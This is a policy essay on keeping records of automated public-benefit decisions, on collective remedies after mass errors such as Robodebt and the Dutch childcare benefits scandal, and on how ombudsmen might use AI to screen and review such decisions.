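The Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, enacting the postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. It moved these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those that decide who is eligible for public benefits. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates, including August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) still gave December 2027 as the start of the checks by organisations that use these systems.

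The AI Act's minimum of six months is a short time to keep a log. Ruth complained in September about a cut in March, so her agency might already have deleted the log. Australia's federal ombudsman can't refuse a complaint as too old unless the person has known about the problem for more than a year. A government could go beyond the Act's minimum and require agencies to keep logs for as long as people can complain.

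The Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The right to an explanation is in a later chapter, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed sections, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

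The Omnibus, published on EUR-Lex, also allows the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, to order a company or agency to keep all the data and documents needed to check its compliance. The power covers only systems the office supervises, such as those whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it normally doesn't apply to an agency that only uses such a system. An ombudsman with a similar power could stop an agency's routine deletions on the first day of an investigation.

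### Experts who used AI to assess funding bids

Sometimes even the agency doesn't know that software contributed to a decision. In late 2023 a Polish company applied unsuccessfully for a grant from the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups and small firms. The company complained that the outside experts who assessed its bid had delegated the work to AI.

The agency running the competition asked the experts whether they had used AI, and some said they had. The agency established that they had used it to edit their reviews and research background information, and concluded that this hadn't affected the result. In February 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the rules on experts' use of AI. In her opening letter, in *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)*, she nonetheless accepted the agency's explanation of how it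 had evaluated the bid.

The European Ombudsman announced the outcome on 30 October 2026 in *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026). According to the summary in the Ombudsman's *Search inquiries*, the Commission had recently told experts that they could use outside AI tools only for ancillary tasks and must document that use. Anjinho called this an improvement, but thought it was "not optimal" that experts had to hand over the documentation only after a complaint. She suggested that the Commission explore ways for experts to provide it proactively.

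The Commission doesn't have to follow this suggestion, but the cost argument for it is fairly strong. An expert who has just finished a review can describe their use of AI in a minute or two. Two years later, the agency has to find the expert, ask what happened and rely on their memory. An expert who keeps the note privately may lose it, or write it only once someone complains. Submitting the note with the review would avoid these problems, but wouldn't stop an expert who had delegated the whole review to AI from claiming to have used it only to correct the grammar.

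### Whether the records are worth their cost

Agencies pay for record-keeping, but much of the saving goes to overseers and claimants. An agency may therefore keep inadequate records even when better ones would save money overall.

If better records save 19 hours per review, as in Ruth's case, and overseers review 40 of an agency's 40,000 decisions, the records save 760 hours, or just over a minute for each decision the agency made. A log that the software writes automatically takes officials much less time than that. Typing a reason for every decision, at two minutes each, would take officials about 1,330 hours, more than the records would save. Typing reasons only for the 5 per cent of cases with a sudden change in income would take about 67 hours.

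If a common-cause error forced the agency to reopen every case, better records would save 760,000 hours. Even at a 1 per cent chance of such an error, the expected saving is 7,600 hours, ten times the saving from ordinary reviews. These figures may be too high, because a computer might correct many of the cases whatever the records were like. Most of the value of good records may come from these rare errors, and an agency that has never had one could easily underestimate that value.

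Minimal records take up little space, so storage is a weak reason not to keep them. If each entry takes two kilobytes, about a page of plain text, ten million entries take 20 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Scanned payslips need far more space, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything would require vast storage. Building the log, securing it and keeping old software running cost more than storing a minimal record.

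Privacy is a more serious concern. A log of benefit decisions reveals people's incomes, illnesses and family problems, and police or immigration officials may want to see it. Cobbe and colleagues recommend strict access controls, with a record of who looked at what. An agency can also set a deletion date. It would be reasonable to keep the evidence for a decision as long as the agency can act on that decision. If the agency can demand repayment after ten years, the claimant should still be able to see the basis for the debt then. An agency that finds it too intrusive to keep records that long could give up its right to repayment sooner.

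Reviewers can also have too much to read. Agencies can address this partly by recording less, but mostly by organising their records better, with a one-page summary that refers to the details. Brandes cites a user study of privacy notices which found that how an organisation structures its disclosures affects whether they achieve their purpose. The same probably applies to decision records, though their readers are usually more patient.

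### Records written to please the reviewer

Officials who know that someone will check a record may write what the checker wants to see. Brandes reports that Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation said the change was positive, but some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

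Even honest staff may fill in a form without providing any information. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had submitted to an EU database to explain why they had restricted content or accounts. Eighteen had no written comment explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. The sample is small, a language model did the coding before Brandes checked it, and the platforms are companies that make millions of routine decisions. But a benefit agency also makes routine decisions in bulk, and its staff could fill in forms the same way.

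Revenue NSW's officials tick a box to confirm they are satisfied. The tick is evidence that the official saw the question, but a person can tick a box without thinking. An automatic log of which files the official opened, and for how long, would be harder to fake. But it could be unfair to experienced officials who work quickly, and it would amount to surveillance of staff.

The best protection is a second record that the agency doesn't control. In Ruth's case, the tax office has its own copy of the figure it sent, and the bank has a record of the payment. An overseer who compares a few entries with these outside sources each year can learn whether to trust the rest.

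### Systems that are already running

Many agencies still use software that wasn't designed to keep such records, and changing it may be expensive or risky. An agency can often add a recorder around an old system without changing its code. The recorder saves the input data, the result, the letter to the claimant and a dated copy of the rules. The steps in between remain hidden, but an investigator can still compare the result with the law.

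This works only for future decisions. Canada's directive originally covered only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and the EU exempts older public systems until 2030. These concessions are understandable, but older systems are likely to have the worst records. A government could at least make agencies stop overwriting the systems' inputs now, and leave more expensive changes until the agencies replace the software.

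### Whether anyone has measured the time saved

No published study appears to measure how much review time better records save. Cobbe and colleagues proposed a framework and called for research on putting it into practice. Brandes tested the format of records but didn't ask anyone to use them to review a decision.

The closest evidence is Services Australia's sample, in which staff recalculated debts from evidence already on file in less time than the agency had officially estimated. This is consistent with the idea that missing records slow down review, but debts with good records may also have been easier to recalculate for other reasons.

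An ombudsman's office could run a proper test fairly cheaply. It could take 40 closed cases with complete records and make a second version of each file without the old inputs and rule versions. Two groups of investigators would each review 20 complete files and 20 reduced ones, with the versions swapped between the groups. The office should compare the hours they spent, the errors they found and the wrong conclusions they reached, since an investigator with a thin file might finish quickly by giving up. If complete and reduced files took the 10 and 29 hours guessed for Ruth's case, the test would take about 1,560 hours, roughly one investigator's working year.

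## Correcting cases one by one or all together

Once an agency knows that a fault has affected many decisions, someone has to put them right. The agency can choose from five remedies:

- Individual re-decision: an official decides each case afresh.
- Automatic recalculation: corrected software runs again on the stored data.
- Blanket waiver: the agency cancels or refunds every debt in a group, whether or not the person owed it.
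- Flat payment: everyone in the group gets the same sum, or a sum from a short scale.
- Flat payment with optional assessment: everyone gets the sum, and people who lost more can ask for an individual decision.

A remedy is collective if the agency applies it to a whole group without examining every case, as with a waiver or a flat payment.

| Remedy | Accuracy | Speed | Cost | Who supplies evidence |
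|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual re-decision | Best, if the evidence survives | Slow | High for each person | The agency, the person and often employers or banks |
| Automatic recalculation | As good as the stored data | Fast | Low once the software works | The agency |
| Blanket waiver | Ignores what each person owed | Fast, with a list of names and bank details | Little staff time, but the agency gives up valid debts | Almost nobody |
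| Flat payment | Too much for some, too little for others | Fast | Little staff time | Almost nobody |
| Flat payment with optional assessment | Good for those who apply | Fast at first, then slow | Depends on how many apply | Those who apply |

"Almost nobody" is accurate only if the agency can tell who belongs to the group. If it can't, people first have to prove that they do, or officials have to open the files.

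Suppose an agency has collected 1,000 debts worth $2 million in total. Of these, 400 are correct, 500 are $300 too high and 100 are $6,000 too high, so the agency has taken $750,000 too much. Reviewing one debt takes 10 hours at $85 an hour.

| Remedy | Paid to people | Staff cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic recalculation, with perfect data | $750,000 | Close to nothing | $750,000 |
| Individual re-decision | $750,000 | $850,000 | $1,600,000 |
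| Refund of every debt | $2,000,000 | Close to nothing | $2,000,000 |
| Flat payment of $750 | $750,000 | Close to nothing | $750,000 |
| Flat payment of $500, and the 100 worst affected apply for more | $1,050,000 | $85,000 | $1,135,000 |
| Flat payment of $500, and everyone applies for more | $1,050,000 | $850,000 | $1,900,000 |

The flat payment of $750 costs the same as a perfect recalculation but gives nobody the right amount. The 400 people with correct debts get $750 they are not owed, and the 100 worst affected are still $5,250 short.

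Adding optional assessments fixes the second problem, but it is cheaper than reviewing everyone only if fewer than about 650 of the 1,000 people apply. The agency can't know in advance how many people will apply, and the number may be high if people distrust the agency or think they have nothing to lose by asking.

### Compensation for Australia's cancelled payments

Australia's employment department, DEWR, re-decided one by one the cases of the 964 people whose benefits were cancelled unlawfully under the Targeted Compliance Framework. It used a general compensation scheme for losses caused by defective administration, which it believed required officials to consider what each person had actually lost. DEWR therefore decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payment if an official had properly considered whether to cancel it.

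The Commonwealth Ombudsman described a two-stage process in December 2025. In the first stage, a DEWR officer looked through the existing records. If they showed a loss, the officer recommended paying at least the income support the person had missed. If they didn't, DEWR invited the person to send more information and then looked again. In the second stage, anyone with further losses, such as the cost of a loan or a late fee, had to make a separate claim.

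By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended 651 payments totalling A$936,124.80, an average of about A$1,438. It had paid 604 people. Of the people it had decided not to compensate, 54 had sent more information.

The ombudsman found this process neither fair nor reasonable. The agencies had made the error, yet people had to produce old evidence to challenge a refusal or claim for other losses. For some, more than three years had passed. DEWR first contacted people in June 2025, 11 months after it stopped the cancellations. The ombudsman thought they might have remembered more and found more evidence if DEWR had acted promptly.

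DEWR's letters made this harder. The first one didn't give the date of the cancellation or the reason for it, so people could hardly know which week they needed evidence about. The letter announcing compensation left out the amount, which Services Australia sent separately. Without that figure, people couldn't judge whether to claim for anything else.

The ombudsman recommended inviting people to describe all their losses, including stress, and helping them do so before deciding what to pay. This would have replaced two rounds of evidence with one.

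The ombudsman pointed out that every one of these people had been unlawfully left without money for basic needs, although it accepted that DEWR might still have cancelled some of the payments if an official had properly considered the cases.

DEWR also relied on weak records. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that employment providers gave Services Australia too little information about job seekers' circumstances. A job seeker may have had a good reason for missing an appointment even if the file doesn't contain one.

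Paying everyone would have been fairly cheap. At the average of A$1,438, compensating the other 313 people would have cost about A$450,000. At A$85.17 an hour, the rate the government used in its analysis of income apportionment, that would pay for about 5.4 hours of work on each of the 985 cancellations. If DEWR's reviews took longer than that on average, it spent more on checking than it could have saved by refusing people. (The ombudsman's account doesn't include DEWR's staff hours, and DEWR might have needed another legal basis for paying everyone.)

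### The Dutch childcare benefits recovery

The Netherlands has tried combining a flat payment with individual assessment on a much larger scale. For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly reclaimed childcare benefit from parents, often demanding all of it back over a small mistake, and treated many of them as fraudsters. A risk-scoring model helped choose which applications to check, but officials and strict rules also caused much of the harm.

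In late 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wronged. It set up a recovery agency, known as UHT, to find them. About 69,600 people registered. By the end of 2025 the agency had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the finance ministry's 22nd progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

#### The flat payment and the full assessment

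The agency began with a quick check of each parent's case and paid €30,000 to those who passed. A caseworker then examined what had happened in each year, listened to the parent's account and worked out the compensation. The compensation covered the money wrongly reclaimed, plus 25 per cent of the disputed amount for financial harm and €500 for every half-year the problem had lasted. If the total was below €30,000, the parent kept the €30,000.

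Suppose the tax authority wrongly took €10,000 from a parent and the problem lasted 12 years. Ignoring interest, the parent would be due €10,000, €2,500 and €12,000 for the 24 half-years. The total of €24,500 is below the minimum, so the minimum applies. The half-years are counted until the agency makes its decision, so delay can increase the bill.

By the end of 2025 parents had been awarded these amounts:

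| Amount | Parents |
|---|---|
| Up to €30,000 | 26,532 |
| €30,001 to €60,000 | 11,704 |
| €60,001 to €90,000 | 3,574 |
| More than €90,000 | 1,864 |

The quick check missed many victims. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministry answers to members of the Dutch lower house, reports that 14,805 parents failed the quick check but were recognised as victims in the full assessment. These parents make up about a third of all recognised victims.

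The flat €30,000 payment didn't save much assessment work either, because only 3,337 parents took it and declined the full assessment. Even if every parent recognised late received exactly €30,000, more than 8,000 others must have gone through the full assessment without getting any more money. They did get an explanation of what had happened, and the assessment was the only way to claim for further losses.

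#### Files that took months to assemble

Parents had a right to see their data, and early in the operation they could ask for a "personal file". This file had no fixed contents and included nearly every document about every benefit the parent had received in any year. The agency managed to deliver very few of these files, and most requests remained in a queue.

In 2025 a government-appointed commission led by Van Dam advised the agency to stop making the larger files. The agency switched to a smaller "parent file" with the records relevant to the childcare assessment, and phoned people who were still waiting. Of the 2,376 people it contacted, 1,207 no longer wanted any information.

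Even the parent files ran from a few dozen pages to more than a thousand. Staff gathered them from several systems and blacked out other people's details. The average wait was 91 days in 2025. The agency then added staff, cut the number of checks, blacked out less and bought new software, and the average for 2026 was 45 days as of March. The ministry told the Tweede Kamer that files were no longer delaying the operation.

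To save time, the agency tried giving lawyers files with little or nothing blacked out, in return for a promise of confidentiality. Staff still had to weigh other people's privacy in each file first, so this saved little time. The lawyers also couldn't always share the contents with their own clients, and the agency dropped the idea.

#### Objections and missed deadlines

Parents who disagreed with a decision could object. By the end of 2025, the agency had received 19,903 objections and still had 8,703 to deal with. When an advisory committee takes part, the law allows 12 weeks, plus one six-week extension. In late 2025, the committee's work alone took an average of 21 weeks from the time it had a complete file.

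Courts had set the agency 17,937 deadlines, and it had missed 14,083 of them. By the end of 2025 it had paid more than €59 million in penalties for late decisions. It also couldn't find enough senior lawyers. A trial in which an outside firm handled objections didn't speed things up, partly because of IT problems and difficulties handing over the work.

#### Claims for larger losses

For some parents, the compensation didn't come close to covering a lost job or home. They could claim more, originally from a committee that examined their actual losses. By the end of 2025 the committee had given advice in only 1,403 cases.

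The foundation SGH offers parents another route to compensation. Parents tell their story, and analysts turn it into a list of losses with standard amounts. The average settlement was just over €76,000, on top of earlier compensation. The plan for 2025 allowed for 14,000 settlements, but the foundation completed just over 1,300. In September 2026 it was handling about 300 claims a month and needed to handle at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

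Since December 2025 parents have also been able to enter their losses online. The Ministerie van Financiën described this route as gathering pace in its *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026).

#### The debts that went quickly

As part of the operation, public bodies granted a blanket waiver of debts that recognised parents had run up with them before January 2021. They wrote off about €1.06 billion, and by March 2026 they had finished doing so for 99 per cent of the parents concerned. The waiver depended mainly on who owed the debt and when it arose, so officials didn't have to work out whether the benefits scandal had caused the debt.

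The government also took over overdue private debts but excluded informal loans, such as money borrowed from relatives. It was often impossible to separate the overdue part of these loans from the rest. Parents had to claim for the underlying losses through the slower routes.

#### Staff and money

The recovery agency had the equivalent of 420 full-time staff in January 2021, 2,320 in January 2025 and 1,562 in January 2026. Adding up the years gives roughly 8,000 staff-years, or 12 million hours at 1,500 hours a year. That is about 170 hours for each parent assessed. The figure includes some time spent on payments to children and former partners, but excludes time spent by the foundation, the local councils and the advisory committees.

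The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. The flat payments and full assessments made up just over €1.7 billion of this, about a quarter. The rest went on debts, children, further losses, support and administration. The government had budgeted a total of €11.3 billion. By October 2026 the budget was heading towards €12 billion and thousands of objections were still open, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

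About a quarter of the €4.3 billion budgeted from 2026 onwards is for administration. That is nearly €25,000 for each recognised parent, not much less than the flat payment.

#### What official reviews concluded

The Van Dam commission reported in January 2025. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), it recommended two routes for further losses and a single, generous set of standard amounts. It also advised the ministry to stop checking every list of losses the foundation drew up. These recommendations moved the operation away from individual proof and towards standard payments.

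The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered whether individual parents had suffered racial discrimination. It found discrimination in 28 of the 31 cases it decided, and almost all of it was indirect. Each ruling required an individual investigation, and a flat payment can't establish whether a parent was discriminated against.

Government auditors examined a database of sent and received correspondence, and the Ministerie van Financiën reported in February 2026 that the database was reliable. The recovery operation had not been using it, and the ministry acknowledged that this might affect whether some of its spending was lawful. A full evaluation of the operation is due at the end of 2027.

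### Refunding Robodebt as a class

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, people had to disprove debts based on averaged tax office data, and many had to look for payslips from years earlier.

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund everything people had paid on debts based wholly or partly on these averages. Nobody had to show what they had earned to get a refund. The refunds began that July, and Services Australia paid them straight into people's bank accounts if it had their account details.

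When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in June 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

The Robodebt refund was quick because it depended only on whether a debt used averaged income. Services Australia couldn't tell whether a debt used income apportionment without opening each file. A full refund was also easier to justify for Robodebt than for income apportionment, because an average of annual income is very poor evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

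Some people who got a Robodebt refund had probably been overpaid benefits. The government accepted that loss instead of calculating what each of them owed.

The refund also paid too little to those who had suffered most. Someone who repaid A$2,000 got A$2,000 back, however much stress or hardship the debt had caused. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, meant to compensate people for losing the use of their money, but this averaged only a few hundred dollars each. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the royal commission revealed more about what officials knew.

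### Who should have to rebuild the decisions

Many people think the body that made an error should do the work of correcting it. The agency chose the software and decided which records to keep. It usually holds more of the evidence, and it can search thousands of files at once, while each claimant has to search alone. Many claimants, particularly ill or homeless people, won't apply. An agency that expects to pay for reconstruction also has a reason to keep better records.

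Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that a right to human review after an automated decision leaves the work of seeking that review to the person harmed. The right costs an agency little if few people use it.

Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded from other research that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them. Green instead proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm in writing and get public approval before they use it. This would move some of the work to the agency, and to a time when the evidence still exists.

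The Dutch operation shows how much work the people harmed can be left to do, even when a government intends to be generous. By January 2026, 19,446 parents had a lawyer through a government-funded scheme, but only 254 lawyers were taking part, about one for every 77 parents.

An agency can "bear the burden" by doing the searching, by accepting the loss when the search finds nothing, or both. DEWR searched its own records first, but if they didn't contain enough information, the person had to supply what was missing or go without. Robodebt originally put both burdens on the people with debts, and the refund moved both to the government.

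There is a strong case for making the agency search whenever it already knows whom it wronged. The Dutch recovery agency could identify people whom officials had wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence over other benefits, such as housing benefit, and it paid about 4,800 of them without asking them to apply. Always paying when evidence is missing is harder to justify, because some of the money will go to people who lost nothing.

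#### Paying people who lost nothing

In June 2026 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). At €30,000 or more each, the payments came to at least €600 million. Internal warnings had gone unheeded, and the extra cases had delayed help for real victims.

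The figure comes from seven people closely involved in the assessments, not from an audit or a sample, so it could be far from correct. If it is right, almost half of the recognised parents shouldn't have qualified. The ministry didn't explicitly deny the report, but said it couldn't reach a sound conclusion without reassessing every file. It doesn't plan to reassess them or to ask for the money back.

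A random sample would give a reasonable estimate with far less work. Reassessing 400 recognised parents would give a margin of error of about five percentage points. Even at 170 hours each, this would take 68,000 hours, or a year's work for 45 staff.

It is reasonable to be generous about missing evidence when the payment is close to the likely loss, and more careful when the payment is much larger. In Australia, paying all 964 people would have given each of them roughly what they had missed, and the government could have wasted at most about A$1,440 on any one person. The Dutch minimum payment was often far more than the tax authority had taken. A large flat sum also gives people more reason to apply when they aren't sure they qualify.

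#### Paying too little to those worst harmed

A flat payment does not cover the largest losses, which are also the hardest to prove. The Dutch foundation's settlements averaged more than twice the flat payment and were paid on top of it. By the end of 2025, only 3,348 parents had received compensation for further losses. Nearly 20,000 had applied for it by March 2026.

An agency can find out from its own records that it wrongly took €10,000 from a parent, but not that the parent then lost a job or borrowed from a sister. Someone has to ask the parent. The agency can make this easier for the parent, for example by accepting a believable account without receipts and using standard amounts, as the Dutch foundation does.

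The agency should reconstruct the decision, and the person affected should have to describe only its consequences. DEWR broke this rule by asking people why they had missed an appointment years earlier, since an official should have considered their reasons at the time.

People may also have losses that the scheme doesn't recognise. Dutch children received a separate payment averaging about €7,000. According to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a court in The Hague published a judgment in November 2026 holding the state liable for the harm suffered by one affected parent's children. This is a single case, but the recovery agency has recognised 122,715 children, and paying each of them an extra €1,000 would cost about €123 million.

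#### The cost to taxpayers

The Dutch budget of €11.3 billion, which includes payments to children and former partners and cancelled debts, comes to about €258,000 for each recognised parent. Taxpayers might reasonably ask whether a simpler scheme could have given victims more and cost less to run.

It is hard to tell whether a different flat payment would have worked better, because the Dutch government kept adding to the scheme. A larger payment with no further claims would have saved years of work but cost more for each person paid in error. A smaller one would have wasted less on people who had lost little, but more parents would probably have claimed for further losses. The combined remedy in the invented example becomes expensive when nearly everyone asks for an assessment, and the Dutch scheme assessed most parents by default.

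Making the agency responsible may also improve its behaviour less than the argument implies. The Dutch recovery money came from general government funds, according to the Tweede Kamer. A benefits office has less reason to spend money on avoiding mistakes if it doesn't pay for them out of its own budget. But if it did pay, it might have to cut staff who handle current claims, making other claimants wait longer because of an error they had nothing to do with.

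## Using AI to review automated decisions

Much of the work in the Dutch recovery operation and in Australia's debt sample was finding documents, reading them and redoing calculations. Current AI systems can do a lot of this, because they can read thousands of pages, write and run programs, and work on long tasks with little supervision. They also make convincing mistakes, so an office that uses them has to pay someone to check their work.

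### What AI can take over

Three of the most useful tasks mainly reduce F, the cost of understanding a system.

The first is comparing the software's rules with the statute. AI can link each rule to a section of the Act, then list the rules that have no legal basis and the sections that no rule implements. For Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations, the list would probably have included the amended section with the word "may", since the software had no step for the new discretion. If AI cut a quick legal check from 40 hours to 10, ten investigators could check all 275 systems on the New South Wales list in about two months, and recheck a system whenever its Act changed. A lawyer would still have to decide what the Act means, because AI could not settle a dispute like the one in the Revenue NSW case, where a senior barrister and the Solicitor General disagreed about how much an official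 had to consider.

AI can also write test cases. To test the software that handles Ruth's benefit, it could quickly produce thousands of incomes on either side of each limit, along with unusual cases such as two employers or a missing figure. The expected answers are harder to get right. If AI misreads the Act when working them out, correct software will fail the test and faulty software may pass, so a person should work out a few dozen by hand.

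Using AI to rebuild the calculation may save the most time. AI can write the independent program and run it on all 40,000 cases, leaving staff to investigate those where the result differs from the actual payment. If 3,000 payments differ for four reasons, staff need to understand four problems and open a few cases for each. They also have to check the AI's interpretation of the Act.

Using AI to find and summarise files mainly reduces c, the cost of each further case. Dutch officials had to assemble files of up to a thousand pages and black out other people's details. New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman suggests that agencies answering information requests use AI for a similar job, finding the relevant material and proposing redactions for a first draft.

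An investigator can check an AI summary of a case file by opening the pages it cites. At two minutes a page, reading a 500-page file takes nearly 17 hours, while checking 20 citations at three minutes each takes one hour. But checking citations won't reveal evidence the summary left out, such as a payslip. Staff could estimate how often that happens by reading one file in twenty in full.

AI can help an overseer choose which cases to review by grouping similar complaints and flagging odd decisions. For example, it might find that five officers are each handling a complaint about the same cut on the same date. A person should check that the grouped complaints have a common cause, and should also read the ones that fit no group, because those may come from people with unusual problems. Someone also has to follow up the decisions that AI flags as odd, such as those based on incomes that briefly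 doubled.

### What screening might save

The ten investigators in the earlier example have 15,000 hours a year and 40,000 decisions to oversee. Suppose 1 per cent of the decisions, or 400, are wrong. Suppose also that AI reduces F from 3,000 hours to 1,000 and c from 10 hours to 4. It can screen every decision, and it flags 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the correct ones. All these figures are invented.

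| Method | Decisions staff review | Hours for each | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, without AI | 1,200 | 10 | About 12 |
| Random sample, with AI's help | 3,500 | 4 | About 35 |
| AI screens everything and staff review what it flags | 2,340 | 4 | 360 |

Faster reviews alone still leave more than 90 per cent of the decisions unexamined. Screening helps more, even though about 85 per cent of the decisions it flags are correct.

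In practice, the team wouldn't know that the AI catches 90 per cent of errors without checking some of the 37,660 decisions the AI did not flag. If it checks 299 at random and finds no errors, there could still be up to 377 missed errors (at 95 per cent confidence), so the AI might have caught only about half of all errors. The team has 4,640 hours left, enough to check 1,160 of these decisions. Finding no errors in that larger sample would reduce the possible number missed to about 100.

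Planting known errors is a cheaper way to test the AI. The team could add 100 altered files and count how many the AI flags. The team would learn little about whether the AI catches kinds of error they hadn't thought to plant.

### The "Fourth Settlement"

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) makes an ambitious case for this kind of review. Caputo argues that American government needs expert agencies to deal with complicated problems, but courts, Congress and the public can't easily follow what the experts do. Since 1887, when Congress set up a commission to regulate the railroads, American law has handled this conflict through three successive "settlements". Agencies kept their expertise, and in return had to keep records, give reasons and disclose information. Judges mostly check whether an agency followed the procedure, because they can't tell whether its conclusions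 are right.

Government procedures have accumulated. Revising a single air-quality limit recently took three years and produced 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Caputo's fourth settlement would use AI to make it cheap enough for outsiders to examine the substance of decisions.

Caputo thinks benefit and licensing decisions suit AI particularly well, because officials apply fairly definite criteria to large numbers of people. If thousands of officials decide the cases, correcting one of them on appeal does little for anyone else. If one AI system decides them, a correction applies to every later case. (So does a new mistake.)

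#### The dossier and the audit

Under the proposal, an agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would cover:

- what the system does, and whether officials who review its output actually use their discretion;
- its data, its test results for different groups of people, and attempts to make it fail;
- how the agency monitors it and what has changed;
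- what explanations it can produce for individual decisions;
- who is responsible for it, and what the vendor's contract allows auditors to see.

The question about discretion would have been worth asking Revenue NSW. But the dossier describes a system, so it mostly reduces F. To review Ruth's case, an investigator would still need a record of the $940 and where it came from.

An agency would have to update the dossier and give public notice whenever a change to the model significantly affected its results, its reasoning or the people concerned. This rule wouldn't have caught Australia's unlawful cancellations, because the software stayed the same when the law changed. A government that adopts the idea should also require an update and notice when the law changes.

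Courts would then practise "deference to audit". If an agency had tested and documented its system to a set standard, and independent auditors had confirmed this, judges would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. A challenger could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed. A legal charity might be able to find such a flaw, but Ruth probably couldn't.

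Caputo wants three layers of auditors: units inside agencies, outside government auditors, and a central body for the systems with the greatest impact. American federal agencies reported 445 "high-impact" uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. If understanding one system takes 3,000 hours, as guessed earlier, auditing all of them would take 890 people one year.

#### Whether AI makes oversight cheaper

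The argument depends on the cost of oversight growing more slowly than the systems it covers. Caputo expects this because auditors can reuse one audit for many decisions and an AI auditor could look at every case instead of a sample. Caputo's reply to those who would prefer human reviewers is that "the alternative here is often not human review but no review". Caputo accepts that if audit costs rise in step with the systems' complexity, the dossier will be one more layer of paperwork and the proposal will have failed.

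Caputo assumes that checking an answer generally takes less work than producing it. This is plausible for a whole system, since comparing its rules with the Act takes less time than building the software. It is wrong for Ruth's benefit cut, which took the official less than a second to make and the investigator 10 hours to review, because the investigator had to do the checking that the official skipped.

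Comparing AI review with no review is fair for something like the ten million imaginary fuel grants, which no human team could check. The comparison is less convincing where a cheap human check is available, such as a lawyer reading one section of an Act. AI review can also be worse than none if it gives false reassurance. A claimant who hears that an AI auditor has cleared a decision may drop a good complaint, and a court that defers to the audit would start out favouring the agency.

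### Objections to AI review

An agency and its ombudsman may use the same model, or models trained on much the same text, and so could misread an Act in the same way. Suppose a misreading of the Act causes 300 of the 400 errors in the earlier example. An independent reviewer that catches 90 per cent of errors would miss 40 of the 400. A reviewer that shares the misreading would miss all 300, plus 10 of the other 100. Using a model from another developer should help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. An employer's payslip is better evidence than another model's answer, as is the opinion of a lawyer who reads the Act before seeing the AI's answer.

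Caputo warns that AI vendors may resist audits that reveal a product's limits, or make it expensive to switch to a competitor. The suggested remedies are contracts with audit rights and portable data, and publicly developed AI for core government functions. A vendor may also update a model halfway through an ombudsman's investigation. If an agency disputes a finding, the ombudsman's office needs to know which version of the model it used and what it asked. It should keep those details for the same reasons that agencies should keep their old rules.

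Confidentiality limits which tools an overseer can use. Benefit files are sensitive, and an ombudsman can demand material that the public never sees. An office could run a model on its own computers, but it would have to pay for the equipment and for staff to maintain it.

Investigators may also approve the AI's output without thinking, as officials sometimes do. Caputo suggests monitoring how quickly officials approve AI recommendations and how often they reject them, and requiring written reasons for the most serious decisions. Monitoring speed would expose an official who approved 300 benefit cuts in four minutes. The rejection rate is harder to interpret, because a careful reviewer of an accurate system will also reject few recommendations. Planted errors would be a better test of the reviewers, as well as of the AI.

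Some decisions also involve value judgments, such as how many eligible people a fraud check may wrongly stop. Caputo worries that officials will hide these choices behind an apparently neutral system, and wants agencies to state in the record how they made them. An overseer's own screening tool involves a similar choice. If it flags fewer cases, staff have less to read, but more of the people harmed will not hear from the overseer.

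### How ombudsmen use AI so far

The European Ombudsman has published an account of how her office used AI as of December 2025. Staff could use it to improve drafts, research the law, and summarise and analyse large documents. They also used machine translation for every online complaint and were testing a summary tool and a general-purpose chatbot called GPT@EC. They had to check the output and remained responsible for it.

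The office doesn't allow AI to make decisions or recommendations, judge whether a complaint is admissible, or prioritise complaints. That rules out some of the sorting described above, although grouping similar complaints would give AI a smaller role if staff still chose which to take up.

GPT@EC belongs to the European Commission, which the ombudsman investigates. Under their agreement, Commission staff can't see the ombudsman's case material without permission, and nobody may use that material to train models. This solves much of the confidentiality problem, but the ombudsman still depends on the Commission to keep the tool running, which is awkward for an independent overseer.

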